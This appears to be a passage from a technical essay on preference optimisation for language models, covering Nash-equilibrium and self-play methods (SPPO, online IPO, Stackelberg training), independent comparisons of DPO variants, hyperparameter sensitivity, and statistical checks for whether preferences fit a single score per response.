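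*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies this idea to language models. A preference model supplies the win rates, and each player also pays a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. It satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y preferred to π)/β),

where P(y preferred to π) is y's win rate against the policy's own responses. This resembles the RLHF solution, except that π appears on both sides.

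With a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium in the two-thirds cycle is still the equal mixture. If the reference policy produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the equilibrium at β = 0.1 is about 47% A, 17% B and 35% C. C gains because it beats A, which the reference policy overproduces. At β = 0.01, all three shares are within about two percentage points of a third. If annotators compare each pair equally often, DPO would leave the 60–20–20 split unchanged at any β. In the summary-length example, medium summaries have a 34% share with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, so the penalty largely removes the winner-takes-all effect.

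### A self-play algorithm step by step

Solving for the equilibrium directly is impossible with so many possible responses, so researchers approach it through self-play, in which the policy competes against itself. Huang and colleagues describe self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which repeats four steps:

1. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current policy π_t.
2. Use the preference model to estimate each response's average win rate p against the K samples.
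3. Train the next policy to minimise the average of (log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − η(p − ½))², where η sets the size of the step.
4. Replace π_t with the new policy and sample again.

Suppose η = 1 and a response wins 70% of the time. The target for its log-ratio is 0.2, so its probability should rise by 22%. A response that wins 30% of the time has a target of −0.2, so its probability should fall by 18%. If training hits every target, the new policy is the old one with each response's probability multiplied by exp(ηp), where p is its win rate, and then rescaled. This rule is known as multiplicative weights.

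DPO's loss, −log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l)), depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. SPPO sets a separate target for each response, so its loss increases when a winning response becomes less likely. These targets are finite, while DPO keeps widening the gap when a pair has only one label. SPPO measures change from the previous round's policy, while DPO uses a fixed reference policy and fixed pairs.

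Huang and colleagues study a more general version of SPPO and prove a bound on its duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. It applies only to the average of all the policies produced along the way, whereas developers would normally use the last one.

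In the two-thirds cycle, the last policy never gets closer to the equilibrium, which is the equal mixture. The win rates of the three responses always average one half, so before rescaling, an update leaves the average of their log-probabilities unchanged. Rescaling then lowers that average, which is highest at the equal mixture. The policy therefore circles the equal mixture and drifts away from it. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy can damp this motion.

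Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that a modified rule, optimistic multiplicative weights, does make the last policy converge, and that convergence is fast after an initial period. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. The two-thirds cycle has such an equilibrium, but a prompt does not if any of its responses loses to all the others. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that few guarantees exist for learning from fresh comparisons, because the policy has to do well against opponents that adapt to it.

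### What self-play gained in chat tests

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with three rounds of SPPO, using win rates from either a Bradley–Terry model or a GPM. The third-round results on AlpacaEval 2.0 were as follows.

| Source of win rates | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 42.1% | 40.0% |
| GPM, 2B | 45.6% | 36.1% |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 40.9% | 42.6% |
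| GPM, 8B | 41.6% | 39.5% |

The policies trained with GPM wrote responses 17% longer with the small preference model and 22% longer with the large one. The paper also tests a variant of SPPO that uses average log-odds instead of win rates. Across both algorithms, both model sizes and all three rounds, GPM had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but the lower length-controlled win rate in 10. Its advantage may therefore come mostly from longer responses.

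Huang and colleagues did better with HRC, which reached a length-controlled win rate of 43.0% with SPPO. A schedule that starts with the reward part and gradually adds the cyclic part raised this to 44.75%. Their formula gives the cyclic part a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, and the reward part a weight of at least 1.58 throughout. The best policy therefore came from training mainly on the reward part, so its win rate is only weak evidence that reproducing cycles is useful.

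### Online IPO as equilibrium learning

IPO also leads to the equilibrium if its data come from the current policy. Ordinary IPO favours responses with a high win rate against a fixed distribution μ. In online IPO, the policy generates two new responses at each step and a preference model estimates which is better. The loss is unchanged, but μ is now the policy itself, so the equation for IPO's solution becomes the self-referential one given above for the Nash equilibrium. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves this and shows that the average gradient points in the same direction as self-play's.

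Online DPO and online IPO generally have different solutions. Suppose there are only two responses, 80% of people prefer A, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. Online DPO learns to choose A 80% of the time, because it matches the policy's log-odds to those of people's preferences, which are 1.39. Online IPO learns to choose A 57% of the time, because it sets the log-odds to the difference between A's and B's win rates against the policy, which is always 0.3. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only if people are evenly split.

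One experiment compared online methods on article summaries, using a 770-million-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter preference model. With PaLM 2 as the judge, online IPO beat online DPO 60.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across random seeds, and a reinforcement learning baseline 79.1% of the time. The baseline's checkpoint was chosen after 10,000 training steps, while the other methods could use the best checkpoint from 30,000.

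The equilibrium alone doesn't explain online IPO's lead, because Nash-MD-PG, the algorithm from the original Nash learning paper, approaches a similar equilibrium but lost to online IPO 62.1% of the time and did no better than online DPO. Calandriello and colleagues suggest that IPO learns more efficiently because each update uses both responses in a pair, whereas Nash-MD-PG updates only one.

Nash-MD-PG trains the current policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. In the original summarisation experiments, giving the reference policy a weight between 0.125 and 0.375 worked better than pure self-play or a fixed opponent. According to the paper, its comparison with RLHF also depends on the quality of the preference and reward models, which were trained separately.

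All these methods lose much of DPO's simplicity because they need fresh responses throughout training and a pairwise judge that remains accurate as the policy changes. Calandriello and colleagues' full run of 30,000 steps took about 36 hours on 16 Google TPU chips, even with a policy of under a billion parameters.

### Letting one player move second

Pásztor and colleagues object that a randomised equilibrium can be undesirable when users need consistent answers. They replace the simultaneous game with a sequential one, called a Stackelberg game, in which a Leader gives a response and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. In a cycle, the Follower answers A with C, B with A and C with B, so the Leader picks the response that loses by the smallest margin. With groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, that is A, which loses to C 60% of the time. B would lose 65% of the time and C 75%. Without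 a KL penalty, neither player needs to randomise.

The Follower is also useful when a user asks for another answer. Suppose a user likes A best and the three groups are equally large. Two draws from the equal mixture include A 56% of the time. A random first response followed by the Follower's reply includes A 67% of the time, and a third response guarantees that A is included. But any method that never repeats an answer would do equally well here, so the example doesn't show that the Follower needs information about people's preferences.

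One network can play both roles, because the Follower's prompt just adds the Leader's response and a request to improve it. Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B this way. By the preference model's scores, the Leader tied with Nash-MD-PG, winning 50.3% of the time. The Follower beat Nash-MD-PG 59.4% of the time and its own Leader 60.5% of the time. Part of this gain comes from extra computation, because the Follower's answer takes two generations instead of one.

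They also trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, with a 70-billion-parameter judge choosing between responses. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |

The chat judge ranks the Follower's responses highest, but the Follower is worse at following explicit instructions than the model was before training. Pásztor and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt is the cause, because the untrained model's IFEval score also drops, to 59.9%, when it is used as the Follower. The DPO model was trained on other models' responses and judgements, so the comparison reflects differences in training data as well as in objective. As with SPPO, the convergence guarantee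 covers only the average policy.

### Should a policy reproduce cycles?

A cycle may not reflect anyone's actual preferences, because pooling different people's judgements can create one, and so can an unreliable judge. A more flexible preference model will fit these cycles too. Skew symmetry removes the effect of answer order from the model's predictions, but it doesn't correct a judge who values accuracy in one comparison and brevity in the next. In the equal two-thirds cycle, randomising gives every user their least favourite answer a third of the time, so finding out which group each user belongs to would serve them better.

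Halpern and colleagues accept that pooling can create cycles but draw the opposite conclusion. If one policy has to serve everyone, a fixed answer must break the cycle at an arbitrary point. With a Bradley–Terry fit, the mix of comparisons in the data can determine that point, as it did when uneven sampling put A first. The equal mixture doesn't depend on how often people compared each pair, and it favours no group. Randomising also has drawbacks only where there is real disagreement, because the von Neumann winner gives a single answer whenever one response beats all the others.

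This reply works for cycles that come from differences between people, but not for those that come from unreliable judging, where an equilibrium policy would randomise between responses because of judges' mistakes. With a model that separates the ranking from the cycles, developers can instead let the cyclic part absorb the inconsistencies and train the policy on the reward alone. That goes back to using one score per response, and it would also discard any real disagreement that the cyclic part had captured.

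## Do the revised preference models work better in practice?

The teams that proposed the methods reported nearly all the gains described so far. Differences are much smaller in independent comparisons. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model on the same preference pairs with eight different losses. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β and usually three or four learning rates, then compared the best results.

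Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and ORPO by the log-odds of producing it, so neither needs a reference policy. The other four are pointwise, meaning they also push each response's score up or down separately.

| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Maths, Qwen2.5 7B | Maths, Qwen2.5 14B |
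| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT only) | – | 35.6% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

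The summaries column shows win rates across 500 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The sampling error is about 1.3 percentage points, so only ASFT is clearly behind. The maths columns average six tests. Every loss improved on SFT by 6 to 9 points, and none beat DPO. The standard deviation across four seeds was at most 0.7 points, but this appears to reflect repeated answer generation rather than repeated training.

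The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses held up best after tuning. On the Arena-Hard chat test with Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5% and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%, with confidence intervals of nearly 2 points either way. The pairwise losses also did better on AlpacaEval 2 with length control. Gorbatovski and colleagues calculated that a random division of the eight losses into two groups of four would favour one group this strongly 1 time in 70 (p = 0.014), the lowest p-value the test can give. The results with the 3B model were mixed.

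Pointwise losses may waste capacity by raising or lowering the scores of all responses to a prompt together, which doesn't change their order. This possible waste is a reason against fixing likelihood displacement by giving each response its own target, as Cal-DPO does.

Other training choices affected win rates far more than the choice of loss did. ORPO normally combines SFT and preference training in one stage, and splitting them into two stages raised its length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%. Adding a tuned β to ASFT raised its win rate on summaries by 43 percentage points.

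All four pairwise losses in the comparison assume one score per response. DPO, SimPO and ORPO use a logistic link, while IPO in effect uses a linear one, and the choice of link made no clear difference to the results. The comparison doesn't cover tie models, mixtures of annotator types or general preference models, so it isn't evidence for or against them.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 1.5B five times each with DPO and 19 variants, using synthetic preference pairs from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. No variant significantly beat DPO after correction for the 19 comparisons, and SimPO did significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

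This test could easily have missed a useful improvement. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs, so a variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass. ORPO led by 4.1 points and DPOP by 3.9, and neither passed. Li also used each method's default settings instead of tuning them.

A bug in the training code had stopped the seed from changing the order of the data. After fixing it, Li retrained five methods three times each. IPO scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6, so IPO's lead looks real in that setting. But with a 7B model, DPO led IPO by 83.9% to 81.4%. Five training methods, including SFT and reinforcement learning, were also 19 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.5 points apart on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

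According to *ConfPO* (2025), SimPO improves significantly on DPO in chat tests, while many other variants have no consistent advantage. The controlled studies support the second claim better than the first. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests with Mistral 7B, SimPO was best on Arena-Hard and IPO on AlpacaEval, and DPO beat SimPO on maths at both sizes. In Li's study, SimPO was the worst offline method at 1.5B and the best at 7B. Li attributes this reversal largely to answer formatting, since GSM8K scoring counts correct answers as wrong if they are misformatted.

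### How much tuning matters

DPO's results are sensitive to its settings. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five sizes of Qwen3 with many combinations of β and learning rate. For the 4B model, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's whole gain over SFT was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its starting point. They trained each combination with only one seed, so chance probably accounts for some of the range.

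The best settings for one model or dataset were often poor for another. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests, the best β for DPO ranged from 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B on chat data to 0.1 for Qwen2.5 7B on maths. A comparison that fixes β at 0.1 can therefore put DPO at a serious disadvantage.

*LSC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way of controlling DPO's learning signal, shows how much the choice of β can change a new method's lead over DPO. With β = 0.01, the new method's length-controlled win rate was 22.7%, compared with 19.2% for DPO. With β = 0.10, both win rates fell, to 19.1% and 8.7%, and the lead grew from 3.5 to 10.4 percentage points because DPO's fell further. Being less sensitive to β is useful, but it isn't evidence of a better preference model.

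### Other reasons for a higher score

AI judges tend to favour longer answers. A method that lengthens responses can therefore win more comparisons without modelling preferences any better, and GPM may have done so. Some studies, including *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), still report only raw win rates.

Using a second judge helps only if it has different biases. Mahadik and colleagues scored the same responses with a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge. For models of 1.7B and above, the two judges' rankings of the settings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98, but both judges could still share a preference for longer responses. For the 0.6B model, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its responses were too similar in quality to rank reliably.

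Many reported gains are also small compared with their sampling error. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports typical standard errors of 1 to 2 points. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 1.5 points, they must differ by about 4 points for the difference to be clear. Testing both models on the same prompts can lower that threshold, while variation between training runs raises it. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

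Labels from answer checkers contain no cycles and no disagreement between people, so a gain on such data, like BPO's, can show that a loss trains well but not that it describes human preferences better.

Newly generated responses can also improve results. In Li's study, reinforcement learning scored 58.0% on GSM8K with the 1.5B model, 8.9 points more than DPO. But it used a different training signal as well as new responses, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The same problem affects *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), where models had to produce audio settings in a fixed format. Models trained using DPO with a low β often broke the format. Those trained with reinforcement learning always followed it, even without a KL penalty, but their training also explicitly penalised format errors. Comparisons of self-play with offline DPO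 have this weakness too, because self-play changes both the preference model and the source of the responses.

Better preference pairs can improve results without changing the loss. "On the Role of Preference Variance" trained models with DPO on selected prompts, favouring those where some responses clearly beat others. Training on the selected half of the prompts consistently gave better results than training on a random half.

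### Isolating the preference model

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, came close to isolating the effect of the preference model. They relabelled HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant with a judge model, then trained a one-score reward model and a pairwise preference model on the new labels. They used each of these models, and the judge itself, to train Pythia-2.8B with reinforcement learning. They then used the same judge to measure the win rate against the starting model. They tried three objectives and four values of β, giving 12 results for each combination of preference model and dataset.

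| Preference model used in training | HH-RLHF, average (best) | OpenAssistant, average (best) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One score per response | 55.9% (70.5%) | 59.3% (66.7%) |
| Pairwise | 57.8% (69.9%) | 58.2% (65.1%) |
| The judge itself | 51.7% (68.4%) | 55.6% (66.7%) |

On HH-RLHF, the pairwise model predicted the judge's labels with 85.2% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for the one-score model, yet the best policies trained with each were about equally good. Training with the judge itself, which was a perfect preference model in this experiment, gave the lowest averages. Zhang and Ranganath found that the final training loss predicted the win rate much better than the choice of preference model did. Difficulty optimising the policy therefore hid any benefit from a more accurate preference model.

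A cleaner experiment would change only the preference model. Raheja and Pochhi separate three choices that new methods often change together: the preference model, the way training limits distance from the reference policy, and the source of the data. The experiment would keep the last two fixed, as follows:

1. Sample several responses per prompt from one policy, and collect enough human judgements on every pair to estimate the preference probabilities.
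2. Train two versions of the same network on these labels, one that outputs a score per response and one that compares pairs, with equal tuning.
3. Train policies against both versions with the same algorithm and several seeds, and match the policies for KL divergence and response length.
4. Ask new people from the same population to compare the two sets of policies on new prompts.

The prompts should include some where the preference log-odds around triples of responses sum to zero and others where they don't. If the pairwise version helps because it represents preferences better, its advantage should be close to zero on the first kind of prompt and grow as the sums move further from zero. An equal advantage on both kinds would suggest another cause, such as easier optimisation.

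### Finding which assumption fails

Developers can check which assumption fails in their own data before choosing a new method. The first three checks below need few or no new labels. The sample sizes are rough guides.

| Check | Data needed | Sign of trouble | Remedy to try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability of preferred responses | 1,000 training pairs at several checkpoints, plus some new responses | Preferred responses lose probability and new responses get worse | Remove pairs of very similar responses, or add a KL penalty on new responses (HyPO) |
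| Calibration | A few thousand held-out pairs with one label each | Responses with a predicted 90% chance of winning win much less often | Stop earlier or smooth the labels; if the curve is still bent after rescaling, learn the link function |
| Altered pair frequencies | The existing pairs with new weights | Implicit reward gaps change more than they do between seeds | If only the policy is affected, a separate reward model or AuxDPO |
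| Relabelling | 500 pairs, with a second label from the same person and one from someone new | People often reverse their own labels | A loss for noisy labels, or a tie model |
| Split by annotator | Annotator identities and dozens of labels from each person | A group's own labels predict its choices better than pooled labels do | Separate rewards or policies for each group, or the correction for differences between people |
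| Sums around triples | Three responses per prompt, with many labels on all three pairs | The sums are further from zero than sampling error allows | A general preference model, if differences between annotators don't explain the result |

Even the best policy can lower the log-probability of preferred responses, so developers need to look at the trained policy's responses to see where the probability went. If those responses are better than the reference policy's, the fall is probably harmless.

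To check calibration, developers should put the two responses in each pair in random order, group the pairs by predicted probability, and compare each group's prediction with the actual share of wins. For a group of 400 pairs predicted at 90%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying all the predicted log-odds by one constant corrects general overconfidence. If the calibration curve still bends after this correction, the logistic link may be wrong.

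A model can be well calibrated even when preferences form a cycle. In the two-thirds cycle, the fitted predictions of 50% are perfectly calibrated when the responses are in random order. Low held-out loss isn't a good guide to response quality either. When Mahadik and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest validation loss, the chat test results were on average 62% of the way from those of the best setting to those of the worst.

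Developers can alter the pair frequencies by, for example, tripling the weight of pairs whose responses differ greatly in length, and then retraining. The weights must not depend on which response won, because that would change the preference probabilities. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy can express the rewards, DPO's implicit reward gaps should stay the same apart from noise. IPO's gaps can change even when both conditions hold, so the check should use the DPO loss. If DPO's gaps do change, repeating the check with a large separate reward model helps to show which condition failed. If that model's gaps also change, the preferences probably don't fit one score per response.

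Having the same people and others relabel the same pairs separates unstable judgements from lasting disagreement. If people repeat their own label 95% of the time but agree with others only 65% of the time, the main problem is differences between people, and a loss designed for noisy labels would wrongly treat minority preferences as mistakes. With 500 pairs, the standard error on the 65% is about 2 points. If both figures are close to 100%, the labels are nearly certain, and IPO or label smoothing would give training a finite target. With an AI judge, developers should also swap the order of the responses.

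When annotators are split into groups, a model trained on one group has fewer labels than a model trained on everyone, so a fair comparison should train the pooled model on an equally large random sample. Repeating the procedure with randomly chosen groups shows how large a difference chance can produce. This check is worthwhile even if the log-odds around triples sum to zero, as they did in the summary-length example.

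### Testing a triple

Suppose 100 people compare each pair, and 60 prefer A to B, 70 prefer B to C and 64 prefer A to C. The Bradley–Terry model would predict 78% for the last pair. The log-odds around the triple sum to

0.405 + 0.847 − 0.575 = 0.677.

The sampling variance of log-odds from n labels is about 1/(n p(1−p)), where p is the observed share. For the three pairs, the variances are 0.042, 0.048 and 0.043, which add up to 0.133, so the standard error of the summed log-odds is 0.36. The summed log-odds are 1.9 standard errors from zero, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. With 200 labels per pair and the same percentages, the standard error would be 0.26 and the sum would be clearly different from zero.

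Testing many prompts with fewer labels each gives a better picture of a dataset. Developers can divide each triple's sum by its standard error, square the result and add up the squares. With 50 triples from different prompts, the total should average about 50 if the Bradley–Terry model holds, and exceed 67.5 only about 5% of the time. If every triple had the percentages above, 20 labels per pair, or 3,000 labels overall, would give a total of around 85. With so few labels per pair, adding half a vote to each side avoids infinite log-odds when a vote is unanimous. Different people should label the three pairs, because otherwise the sampling errors aren't independent and the variance formula no longer applies.

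If the total is too high, the next step is to repeat the test within groups of annotators, with enough extra labels to make up for the smaller groups. If the sums are near zero within each group, pooling created the misfit, and it would be better to model the groups than to reproduce the pooled preferences. If the misfit remains within groups and careless labels don't explain it, the case for a general preference model is stronger.
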